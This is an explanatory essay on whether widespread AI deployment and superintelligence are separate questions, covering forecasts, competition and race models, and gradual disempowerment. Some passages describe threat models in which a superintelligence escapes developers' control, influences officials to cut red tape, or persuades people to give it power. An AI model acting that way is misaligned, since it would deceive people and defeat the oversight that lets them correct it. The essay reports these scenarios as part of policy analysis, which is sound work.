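# Whether widespread AI deployment and the arrival of superintelligence are separate questions

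## The two questions and three senses of "separate"

Many forecasters and commentators expect people to use artificial intelligence (AI) almost everywhere because it is profitable, and treat superintelligence, an AI far beyond the best human minds, as a separate question. They think ordinary AI would keep spreading through offices and hospitals even if superintelligence took decades to build, governments banned it, or it proved impossible. Opponents reply that the same money, chips and rivalries drive both, or that an AI good enough to do any job would spread almost at once. Part of this dispute is about facts, but a good part of it comes from people using the same words for different things.

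### Four terms

Diffusion is the spread of AI into regular use by people, firms and governments. The number of users measures only part of it. The essay *Lab vs. Life* reports that in August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), but most used it so seldom that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Deployment is a narrower term that means putting one particular AI system to work. A company can deploy a system to millions of customers, or it can use the system internally, for instance to write its own research code. With internal use, there may be a great deal of deployment and hardly any diffusion.

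Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, according to the main definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft's AI division, writes in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that AGI has to match human performance at all tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, by the Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), requires AGI only to match the median human on most cognitive tasks.

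Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Writing in Asia Times, a signatory of an October 2025 public statement against building superintelligence defined it in nearly the same way and contrasted it with smarter tools. Genewein and colleagues define it much more strictly. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it would finish perhaps ten times sooner. They exclude AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because it excels in only one field.

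How far apart the two questions look depends a good deal on where these thresholds are set. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", which *The Adolescence of Technology* defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields that can also do whatever a person working remotely can do. Employers would want to buy such a system, so Amodei's threshold puts the top end of commercially useful AI close to the bottom end of superintelligence, whereas the DeepMind threshold leaves a wide gap between them.

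### Capability, deployment, transformation

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that forecasts often conflate. The first is the existence of a capability, when some AI system can perform a task, probably inside the company that built it, and outsiders may have no way to verify it. The second is operational deployment, when widely used products and workflows incorporate the capability but society at large looks much as before. The third is the onset of societal transformation, when AI measurably changes productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage and economists forecast the third, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major labour impact until 2045 may both be right.

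The gaps between the stages have no fixed length. American factories took two to four decades to turn electric power into productivity gains across the sector. Software reaches its users far faster, and Sarma and colleagues accept that a sufficiently capable AI might help deploy itself and so shorten the gaps.

The three stages apply to each capability separately, so superintelligence, as a further capability, has its own three stages and could be built before earlier AI transforms society. The prediction that AI will be everywhere is about the deployment and effects of fairly modest systems, while the prediction that someone will build superintelligence is only about whether an extreme system will exist. The definitions allow these events to happen in any order, so linking the two predictions requires an argument about causes.

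### In time, in cause, in policy

Widespread AI deployment and superintelligence are separate in time if one can arrive long before the other, or without it. They are separate in cause if what drives one does not also drive the other. They are separate in policy if a government or company can stop or slow one while letting the other continue. They can be separate in one of these senses but not in another.

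Genewein and colleagues describe a case in which widespread deployment and superintelligence are separate in time but not in cause. Each year, the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.5, and better algorithms cut the computation needed to run a model of given ability by a factor of about three. Together, these lower the cost of a fixed AI job by a factor of about 4.5 a year, which the DeepMind researchers treat as at least four. At a factor of four, a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. They call the result "Cognitive Industrialization", in which the mental work that today's best systems can do becomes a cheap commodity, even if the best systems stop improving. They make an exception for contests such as cyber-defence, where only the strongest models may be good enough.

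So wide use need not wait for superintelligence. But spending on AI hardware has also grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Multiplying this by the other gains gives 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold yearly growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). They argue that this growth, which makes larger training runs possible, may help drive AI towards AGI and superintelligence. Largely the same trends that make today's AI cheap could therefore also help developers build more advanced AI.

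Widespread deployment and superintelligence could also have different causes and still be hard to separate in policy. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that the advantage of being first would lead people to stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the influence of this argument through later writing. A state with that motive needs no customers, and a firm that buys an AI bookkeeper is not thinking about the race. If these were the only motives involved, the two would have separate causes. But a government that wanted to stop only the race would find both activities on the same kinds of chips, possibly in the same buildings, and would need a way to tell them apart.

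OpenAI has argued for treating widespread deployment and superintelligence separately in policy while pursuing both. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) held that AI at about its 2025 level "should diffuse everywhere" with little new regulation. For superintelligence, it proposed working closely with the governments of several countries and left open whether the whole field should slow down. In 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki listed three goals: an automated AI researcher, a faster economy and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. The same text called for coordinated action that could include slowing frontier development. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* described this combination as somewhat awkward. Deployment and superintelligence are hardly separate in cause when one company pursues both with one budget, but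 OpenAI still believes that outside rules could slow one of them.

It is uncertain whether such a brake would work. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. The request suggests that adequate tools do not yet exist. In a 2026 policy statement, OpenAI predicted that models from around the world, including open ones that anyone can download, will increasingly approach today's frontier. A rule that covers a few laboratories this year may therefore cover less of the field later.

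### Four possible worlds

Answering each question yes or no gives four combinations, and serious people have defended or at least described all of them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University set out what is now called the normal technology view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because its effects come through use. In their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible", depending on the definition.

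Amodei expects powerful AI in much less than five years and, by Lockwood's account, expects it to take another one to five years to reach white-collar jobs. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a research laboratory. Sarma and colleagues describe "economic skeptics", who may accept that technical progress will be fast but expect economic transformation only in the 2040s or later. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Fisher and Severini place among the hardest sceptics, declined to forecast more than ten years ahead and found small effects within that period.

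| | No superintelligence | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Wide diffusion** | AI works its way into most jobs and institutions, and people spend more of their time instructing and checking it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this over decades. The commodity AI that Genewein and colleagues describe would lead here if frontier progress stopped. | Systems beyond any human expert do much of the economy's work and much of its research. Amodei expects something close to this within years, though with a lower bar than superintelligence. |
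| **No wide diffusion** | Progress stalls in a new "AI winter" after a technical plateau, a credit squeeze or a public backlash, and use stays shallow. Sarma and colleagues call the conditions plausible without forecasting them. Acemoglu's small effects come nearest to it. | A laboratory has a superintelligence while clinics, shops and ministries work much as before. Outsiders see little until the company decides to deploy. *AI 2027* passes through this world, and economic sceptics who expect fast technical progress leave room for it. |

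The table doesn't specify dates, and a person's place in it can change with the date. Narayanan and Kapoor say 2027 will be pretty much like 2025, which puts them near the bottom left for that year, but they belong in the top left for some later decade. Amodei's forecast is towards the bottom right for one to five years before it reaches the top right. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to draw up scenarios for 2035 or 2045 because human and political choices could produce radically different futures. That is a fair reason, but it makes their view harder to prove wrong. They do make some narrower predictions, such as that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections.

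### Why "inevitable" needs a date and a condition

Claims of inevitability often lack a date too. Borretti (2026) points out in *On Inevitability* that the word covers the entire future of humanity, in which almost anything will happen, including human extinction. Even if machines are bound to surpass people within a million years, that implies nothing about what anyone should build this decade. Borretti proposes writing "n-inevitable" instead, where n is a number of years. Someone could then claim that AGI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence is 10-inevitable, though Borretti rejects both claims.

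Predictions with dates can be checked, and both believers and sceptics have made ones that proved wrong. Fisher and Severini recall that the historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from coal production, predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. They also note that Theodore Modis, a critic of such curves, estimated in 2005 that internet use would level off at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92% and still rising.

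A forecast's conditions matter as much as its date. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named two conditions for the arrival of a "posthuman" future, that present technological trends continue and that superintelligence is feasible. Fisher and Severini call the position "strong" when it treats the outcome as certain and "weak" when it treats it as probable. Political choices are also among the conditions. For example, someone might claim that some company will have superintelligence by 2036 unless the United States and China restrict large training runs. If neither country restricts them and 2036 ends without a superintelligence, the claim was false. The claim that "superintelligence is inevitable" has no deadline, so another year without superintelligence can't disprove it.

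Borretti's case against 10-inevitability rests on how few people can build superintelligence. By Borretti's count, two companies in one city spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance the frontier slightly, and the same specialists move back and forth between employers. Two is probably too low, since Sarma and colleagues counted four frontier laboratories that released major models within 25 days in late 2025, but four is still few enough that a regulator knows where to find them. A regulator can't locate diffusion in the same way, because it consists of millions of decisions to use tools that already exist. This is the simplest reason to think the two questions are separable in policy, but it weakens with time. If the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling at the rates that Genewein and colleagues report, many others will be able to afford in ten years what only a giant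 company can afford today.

Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. The digital humanities lecturer O'Sullivan makes a related complaint in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that the people who present superintelligence as inevitable also present themselves as the only ones who can make it safe.

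A government needs to know whether it can encourage hospitals and small firms to use AI while restricting the training of more powerful systems. It can do so only if the two are separate in policy. Separation in time would just give it longer to decide. An investor needs to know how much of an AI company's value comes from what customers pay for existing tools, since that part could survive a halt in frontier development. A worker should pay more attention to how much AI is used in their occupation than to announcements of new models, and Sarma and colleagues think labour policy can also respond to displacement as it appears. They advise against waiting in this way on safety, because a dangerous capability can matter before anyone deploys it widely. A voter worried about superintelligence should therefore look at the share of AI research done by AI systems. Sarma and colleagues suggest that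 plans built on long timelines would need revision if that share passed 50%, though the companies keep most of the relevant data private.

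## Does competition make AI use unavoidable, and superintelligence too?

People who call widespread AI use inevitable usually mean that competition will compel it. A firm that adopts AI can do the same work at lower cost, undercut firms that don't, and take their customers. Governments are under similar pressure, because a country whose economy or army falls behind becomes vulnerable to its rivals. If this is right, firms and governments will have to use AI, whatever managers, workers or voters would prefer.

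Suppose two accounting firms earn 10 each if neither uses AI. If only one adopts it, the adopter earns 15 and the other earns 4. If both adopt it, competition makes them pass the savings on to clients as lower prices, and they earn 9 each. A firm earns 5 more by adopting AI whatever its rival does, since it gets 15 instead of 10 if the rival doesn't adopt and 9 instead of 4 if it does. Both firms therefore adopt AI and end up slightly worse off than before, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Their clients gain from the lower prices, so a government has little reason to help the firms agree not to adopt AI.

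The premises hold better in some places than in others. If staff have to check everything the AI produces, a sole adopter might earn 11 rather than 15, and its rival might hardly be affected. A town's only hospital can wait years to adopt AI without losing patients. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that leaders adopt new technology faster when they fear attack or coercion by other countries, so the pressure on states depends on how fiercely they compete. They add that states overwhelmingly rely on technology from abroad. A country can therefore keep up by buying or copying what others make. Fear of falling behind explains the spread of existing AI better than the creation of the next kind.

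### When competition removes choice

In 2015 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works at Google DeepMind, proposed an account of when competition takes away people's choice about technology. Scholars have long argued over technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes a strong form, in which technology dictates social change, from a weaker one, in which society also has some influence on technology. Scholars who study single inventions tend to reject determinism because they find people arguing and choosing at every stage, while those who study centuries find trends that nobody seems to have chosen. Dafoe thinks both groups may be right at the scale they study.

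Dafoe told 80,000 Hours in a February 2025 interview that selection connects the two scales. A few people can build whatever they like, but to spread their way of life they must compete for resources, and eventually their whole society must be able to withstand its neighbours. Dafoe answers the old saying that technology merely opens a door by arguing that military and economic competition then forces people through it.

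The main example is Japan. By Dafoe's account, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until Japan had lost the technology. This lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to open the country to trade. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending with a government determined to learn everything it could from Western industry. Japan had been free to choose only while stronger countries left it alone, and the sea had helped keep them away. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot since then, though politicians who warn of losing ground to an adversary can still win arguments at home.

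Jedlička, drawing on the historian Alex Roland, notes that people make one choice when they invent a technology and another when they adopt it. Perry's ships left Japan little choice about adopting steam power, which other countries already had, but that doesn't mean anyone had to invent it. A similar distinction applies to AI. Rivals can force a company to adopt an AI that exists, but not a superintelligence that nobody has built.

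Dafoe also argues that each breakthrough has a window of time in which it is likely to happen. Some of the central ideas behind neural networks came long before they were useful, because computing was too expensive. Once computing became cheap, so many people could experiment that somebody was bound to find what worked. This argument applies to superintelligence only if many people will be able to afford the experiments, and at today's frontier very few can.

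### The strong form of the argument

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, go much further in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compare humanity to a stream that runs downhill and reaches the valley floor even if people put up barriers. They argue that physics and economics fix the order in which people discover technologies. In 1886, for instance, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium. After more than 10,000 years of separate development, the Aztecs had irrigation, currency, tax officials and cities on a grid, much like the Spanish who invaded them.

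The three founders call the choice between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them "a false choice". They argue that firms that replace workers will outcompete firms that only equip them, because someone with a vacuum cleaner can clean only the room they are standing in, while a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They attribute restraint over nuclear power to the availability of substitutes, and restraint over human cloning to the decades or centuries that any competitive advantage would take to appear. They predict that restraint will fail wherever a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage that people cannot get in another way.

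This claim is about full automation, not superintelligence, but the jobs to be automated include AI research, so full automation would probably help bring about superintelligence. The evidence from simultaneous discovery is weaker than it looks. Hall and Héroult could each work in a modest laboratory without anyone's permission. When only a handful of companies can afford an experiment, there are far fewer independent attempts, and a government could insist on approving each one. Barnett and colleagues also concede that societies may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, but they don't say for how long. A delay of thirty years would separate the two in time for most people now working.

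Critics dispute the idea that technology follows a single fixed path. *No True Scotland* collects cases of premodern societies whose technologies diverged in surprising ways, and concludes that more paths are workable than people assume. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, holds that societies can speed up some technologies relative to others. Kulveit, a researcher who studies how people might lose influence to AI, objects that the Mechanize founders treat humanity's poor coordination as permanent, when it has been improving and could improve further. Dafoe is more cautious about steering. Someone would have to identify two paths that would both work, which investors would pay a lot to know, and then predict where each leads. Stopping at a known point is easier, since it requires forecasting only one path.

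### Why the incentive might run out

Borretti, who argues that few companies can afford to build superintelligence, also denies that market forces will lead those companies to build it. Borretti thinks the spread of nuclear weapons would once have been easier to call inevitable than superintelligence is now, because Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted them and even North Korea eventually built one. By contrast, only the United States and China are in the AI race.

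Borretti also argues that a company may not profit from building superintelligence. A firm that buys an AI bookkeeper keeps the savings, but a company that builds a machine far more capable than itself may lose control of it, and then no human would own what the machine produces. If so, the profit motive behind ordinary AI doesn't extend to superintelligence, and the two have separate causes. Borretti applies the same reasoning to governments. If Americans can understand that building superintelligence would be catastrophic, so can the Chinese, and neither country gains by winning a race that destroys both. Borretti adds that rich societies already forgo plenty of profitable technology.

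All of this depends on people believing they would lose control. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) agrees with Borretti that AGI would absorb power instead of granting it, but writes that companies see a chance to capture a large part of the world's $100 trillion of annual output, and governments see a military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons. Aguirre adds that each participant thinks it would be the best steward of the result. An executive who expects to keep control has the same reason to build superintelligence as to build a better AI bookkeeper.

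Borretti also writes that the AI companies have little political power to resist regulation, which is doubtful. Jedlička describes a network of technology companies, banks, investors and defence agencies around the leading laboratories, and a US administration that regards this network as critical to military dominance. A company with that backing is much harder to stop than to locate.

### An illustration with three developers

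Whether self-interest is enough to stop a race depends on how large the danger is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three developers each decide whether to race towards superintelligence. Racing brings a developer 5 in new revenue. Each racer also adds a probability p of a disaster that costs every developer 100. (For simplicity, the probabilities just add up, so three racers create a risk of 3p.)

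A developer that races gains 5 and adds 100p to its own expected losses, so it benefits from racing as long as p is below 5%. But it also adds 100p to the expected losses of each of the other two. Each additional racer therefore gains the three developers 5 in total and adds 300p to their combined expected losses, so they benefit as a group only if p is below about 1.7%. When p is between about 1.7% and 5%, each developer does better by racing, even though all three would do better if none of them raced.

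| Risk that each racer adds | A developer's net gain from its own racing | Result for each if all three race | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +4 | +2 | All three race and profit |
| 3% | +2 | −4 | All three race and lose |
| 6% | −1 | −13 | Nobody races |

Borretti in effect argues that the risk is far above 5%, so anyone who understands it will stop without being forced. At 3%, understanding the risk isn't enough to make the developers stop, and they need an agreement that binds all three.

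Disagreement about the risk makes things worse. Suppose the true risk is 6%, but three developers estimate it at 1%, 6% and 12%. The most optimistic developer expects a net gain of 4 and races, while the other two stay out. All three now face a 6% chance of losing 100. Having more developers makes it more likely that at least one is this optimistic, so Borretti's point about small numbers matters here too.

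The example so far assumes that a developer that stays out loses no business. If customers instead leave any developer whose rivals have better models, and it loses 5 as a result, it will join a race at any risk below 10%, but still won't start one above 5%. Between 5% and 10% there are two stable outcomes, one in which every developer races and one in which none does. Each developer would be content to stay out if it could be sure the others would too, so a treaty with inspections might be enough to prevent a race. Ordinary AI use can also encourage a race, because the more business a developer stands to lose by falling behind, the more risk it will accept to keep up.

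Most of the damage might fall on people who have no stake in the companies. Suppose the rest of the world loses 9,700 in the disaster, on top of the developers' 300. When everyone's losses are counted, racing is worthwhile only if p is below 0.05%, or below 0.5% if each racer's customers also gain 45. The developers' own thresholds don't change, so at a risk of 1%, three developers who cooperated perfectly would still race. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, and if its loss is capped at 20, racing is worthwhile for it at any risk below 25%. An agreement among developers therefore can't replace laws or liability rules that make them count other people's losses.

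### Small steps, and tools that become agents

Developers decide whether to release each slightly better model, rather than deciding once whether to build superintelligence, and the last improvement usually paid for itself (though developers' own records would have to show how far customers' money covers training). Suppose a developer plans ten releases, each worth 5. Nine are harmless and one carries a 30% chance of a disaster that costs the developer 100, but nobody knows which one it is. If the developer knew, it would skip that release, because it could expect to lose 25. Since it doesn't know, the first release seems to carry a 3% risk of disaster, an expected loss of only 3, and it goes ahead. Even after nine releases without a disaster, the estimated risk of the tenth is only about 4%, so it makes that release too. Borretti's argument about self-interest assumes that developers can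 recognise the dangerous step before they take it.

Customer demand may also make ordinary AI more autonomous. Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the idea of "tool AI", described a tool as software that works out which action would best serve some purpose and shows the answer to a person. An agent works out the action and then carries it out. Google Maps is a tool, and a self-driving car is an agent. Many people have hoped that society could get most of the benefits of advanced AI from tools alone.

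Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to doubt that people will stay involved in work done by AI. The first is economic and rests on Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest step in a process limits how much the whole can speed up. Suppose a job takes nine hours of work by an AI and one hour of checking by a person. Removing the person would save the employer only 10% of the time. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, the job takes 1.09 hours, nearly all of it checking, and removing the person would make it about twelve times as fast. Keeping a person involved therefore slows the work proportionally more as the AI improves. The second reason is that people may stop being useful as checkers. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, the human partner once added a good deal, but from around 2007 victories increasingly came from exploiting the humans'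 mistakes.

Gwern's second reason is that agents learn better. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think will learn more from the same resources than one that only receives what people give it. An agent can also act like a tool by only answering questions, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool, provided it has had enough experience to learn when not to act.

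AI companies have moved toward agents, as Gwern expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that they make their AI more agentic because it is good business and users want it. But users can want autonomy without wanting superintelligence. Someone who wants an agent to file their taxes needs it to be reliable, not exceptionally intelligent. Gwern's second reason therefore matters more here, because it implies that the methods that make an agent useful also make it more intelligent. Gwern also acknowledges that regulation, or the fear of rare but very bad failures, may slow or stop the adoption of agents.

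Aguirre thinks society can keep most of AI's benefits by restricting systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, which is how he defines AGI. Developers could still build very capable systems that lack at least one of these traits. A medical AI, for example, could be highly intelligent and autonomous but know nothing outside medicine. Policy could then separate deployment from superintelligence even if Gwern is right about demand, although regulators would have to keep enforcing the restriction despite demand from customers who wanted all three traits. Economists can at least estimate what such a restriction would cost, and a RAND analysis compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World" of autonomous systems that can copy themselves.

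Eric Drexler's 2019 report on Comprehensive AI Services describes another alternative to the general agent. Drexler pictures advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each for a bounded task such as translation or chip design, including some that help develop new services. People could then have superhuman performance in every field without anyone building a single agent with goals of its own. This may well be safer, but the collection as a whole could still count as superintelligence. Because companies would have assembled it by selling one useful product after another, superintelligence would be harder to separate from ordinary commerce.

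### Losing influence without superintelligence

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that competition might do great harm even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. They say economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed people to function. Once AI can do the work better or more cheaply, managers and officials come under pressure to leave people out, and those who refuse lose ground to competitors. Workers lose their wages and their say in economic decisions. AI-generated material comes to dominate culture and changes what people want. Governments rely on AI to draft and carry out policy, and need their citizens' cooperation less. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse, and no AI has to seize power. However, the argument assumes AI that outperforms human experts in many fields, and such AI would be close to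 AGI.

The process could begin earlier. *Who's in Charge? (2026)*, which examines how people use AI models in practice, points out that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, but their output reflects human values less well, important work will drift away from those values while people are still nominally in charge. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry (2026)* formally models a later stage, when AI systems pursue resources that humans hold. In the model, laws that protect people last only while an AI would lose a lot by breaking them, relative to what it can produce.

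The main reply comes from Tom Davidson, who argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that even if nobody earns a wage, people will still own the capital, AI can invest it for them, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. If their AI is aligned, meaning that it does what they intend, it will warn them before they lose power, and they are few enough to agree on a response. Davidson therefore thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either involve misaligned AI or end with a small group of humans in control of everyone else. He guesses that a world where all humans lose power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either of those, and adds that a gradual process would leave time to react.

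Jedlička also expects people to organise against losing their livelihoods, and objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that speeds the process up but none that slows it down. *How to Count AIs (2026)* similarly argues that humans will still be able to vote and to regulate AI. Defenders of the scenario answer that legal ownership doesn't guarantee control, and that property rights depend on the state enforcing them. Giving every citizen a loyal AI adviser might not help much either. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that companies and states would use their own AI to coordinate far better than individuals could, so people would still need a state committed to protecting their influence.

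Davidson's point about small numbers is strongest when applied to building frontier AI. Adoption depends on millions of employers, so a dozen leaders can't settle it among themselves, though they can pass laws about it. The version Davidson finds most convincing, in which the owners of capital and AI keep their power and most other people lose theirs, is also bad enough to worry voters. A ban on superintelligence would not prevent it, because employers only need AI that can do the job as well as a person for less money.

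## Would a truly capable AI spread quickly? The dispute among commentators

Competition may push firms and governments to use AI, but it doesn't determine how quickly they will do so. The use of today's systems is a poor guide to how fast a more capable AI would spread, because today's systems still fail at much of what employees do. Commentators therefore argue about a hypothetical case in which a developer has an AI that can do any office job as well as a good employee. Some expect such a system to take decades to change most workplaces. Others expect employers to buy it almost at once. Still others think ordinary employers matter little because a handful of users would be enough.

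### Limits outside the machine

Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold the normal technology view, divide progress into stages. Their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute defines invention as developing new AI methods such as large language models, innovation as turning them into products, and adoption as deciding to use those products. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* also distinguishes two kinds of change that follow once a product exists. People have to learn to use it, which is slow but fairly predictable. Organisations and laws may also have to change, which requires many people to agree and may not happen at all. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

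Amdahl's law, which Gwern applied to human checkers, also applies here because a better model does little to speed up the later stages. Narayanan and Kapoor also observe that AI often speeds up work that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation and other outside constraints still hold up the slow parts. In law and scientific research, competition can use up the gains. For example, if the lawyers on both sides of a case can draft twice as many documents, neither client is better off.

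Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect gradual effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They think people shouldn't adopt their view because a model disappoints or abandon it because of a breakthrough, so laboratory results alone can hardly test it. A real test would be whether employers still took many years to hand over a job after AI could reliably do all of it. Narayanan and Kapoor are developing measures of when AI agents reach that point in different fields, and they accept that their claims about non-technical barriers will then come under much more pressure.

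On this view, wide use and superintelligence are separate in time. They are also largely separate in cause, because a better model doesn't remove most of what delays a hospital in adopting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on how people deploy AI and worry less about how fast it is developed. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

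### A few eager users

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow adoption comes largely from high-stakes decisions. They compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They attribute much of the delay to safety concerns. For example, the health software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

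The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a mid-2025 reply from the group behind *AI 2027*, dismisses this evidence as outdated because it comes from the 2010s. To use a sepsis predictor, a hospital had to sign a contract, connect the software and train its doctors, whereas a doctor can simply open a chatbot. One of the reply's authors is a physician who types in treatment plans and asks the AI whether it sees any red flags. A growing number of his colleagues do the same, mostly without involving their institutions. The two sides disagree about how common this is. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

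More broadly, the group objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones determine how quickly AI spreads. In July 2025, after an untested update, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Its owner briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the adopters that matter most are AI developers, governments (especially politicians and their staff) and armed forces. The developers face little regulation, know how to use AI better than anyone, and can use a new model for AI research as soon as they have it. That research produces better models, which speed up the research again. If this loop leads to superintelligence, the developer can use the superintelligence to overcome other obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut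 red tape. The group concedes that factories and robots face more barriers, but expects AI to help with those too.

On this view too, wide use and superintelligence arrive at different times, but superintelligence comes first. Use in shops and clinics contributes little to the loop, while use inside the laboratory drives it, so whether the two are separate in cause depends on who is using the AI. A government could in principle restrict how developers use AI in their own research without restricting everyone else's chatbots. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the same group, calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which the group describes in its plan *AI 2040*.

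Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can learn so fast in fields where mistakes are costly. They point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades because companies needed experience on real roads, and safety limited how quickly they could expand each round of testing. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive within months, some after only ten or twenty hours at the wheel. The group says AI took longer because it learns less than a person from the same experience, and expects that to improve. This is a good answer about driving, but it is weaker for drug trials, where even a perfect learner has to wait to see what happens to the patients.

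A related objection would reverse the order of events in *AI 2027*. If general ability comes only from long contact with real problems, developers will have to deploy AI widely before they can build a superintelligence. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, disagrees. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's summary of a November interview (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano thinks a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still leave humans with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it.

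The group's forecasts have a mixed record. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) treated 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, although their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they revised to about 75% in July 2026. By November, however, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had projected for five months later. They now expect an AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. The argument about a few key adopters depends most on this speedup in AI research, the part of the scenario that is running ahead of schedule.

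### Intelligence or power?

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the idea of superintelligence. They don't think intelligence can be measured on a single scale that runs from animals through people to machines, and they consider it the wrong thing to measure. They argue that what matters for society is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. In their view, people owe their abilities mainly to their mastery of tools, and AI is another tool.

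The AI Futures Project answers with a 2017 parody in which Garfinkel and colleagues used similar reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. Size is hard to define too. A snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person by some measures and smaller by others, but a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person.

That deals with the problem of definition, at least in extreme cases, but the point about power remains. A brilliant system with no money, no robots and nobody willing to act on its advice can do very little, and the people around it decide how much access to give it. Much depends on another of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions, that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are wrong, a system could talk people into giving it power, and controls on deployment would offer much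 less protection.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will far surpass people at relatively few real-world tasks, as it has in chess. They argue that in many others, the best humans are already close to the limit that chance imposes. The AI Futures Project sees no reason to put the limit there. Expert forecasting has improved repeatedly since the 1980s, as researchers first identified unusually good forecasters and later found better ways to combine many people's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people improve along with their tools, so the fair comparison is between an AI and a trained team that also has software.

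AI has since pulled ahead in at least one more field, mathematics. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, notes that an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Mathematics is a more important exception than chess, but it is still more like chess than like forecasting an election, because mathematicians can check a proof step by step.

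### Is slow adoption an excuse for weak AI?

In *Dario Amodei*, an interview from February 2026, Patel told Anthropic's chief executive that diffusion is "cope", something people blame when a model can't do the job. Patel argued that employers pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages even though hiring is a hassle, and that an AI should be far easier to bring in. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and its copies could share what they know. An employer could also avoid the risk of a bad hire by running more copies of a model it had already vetted.

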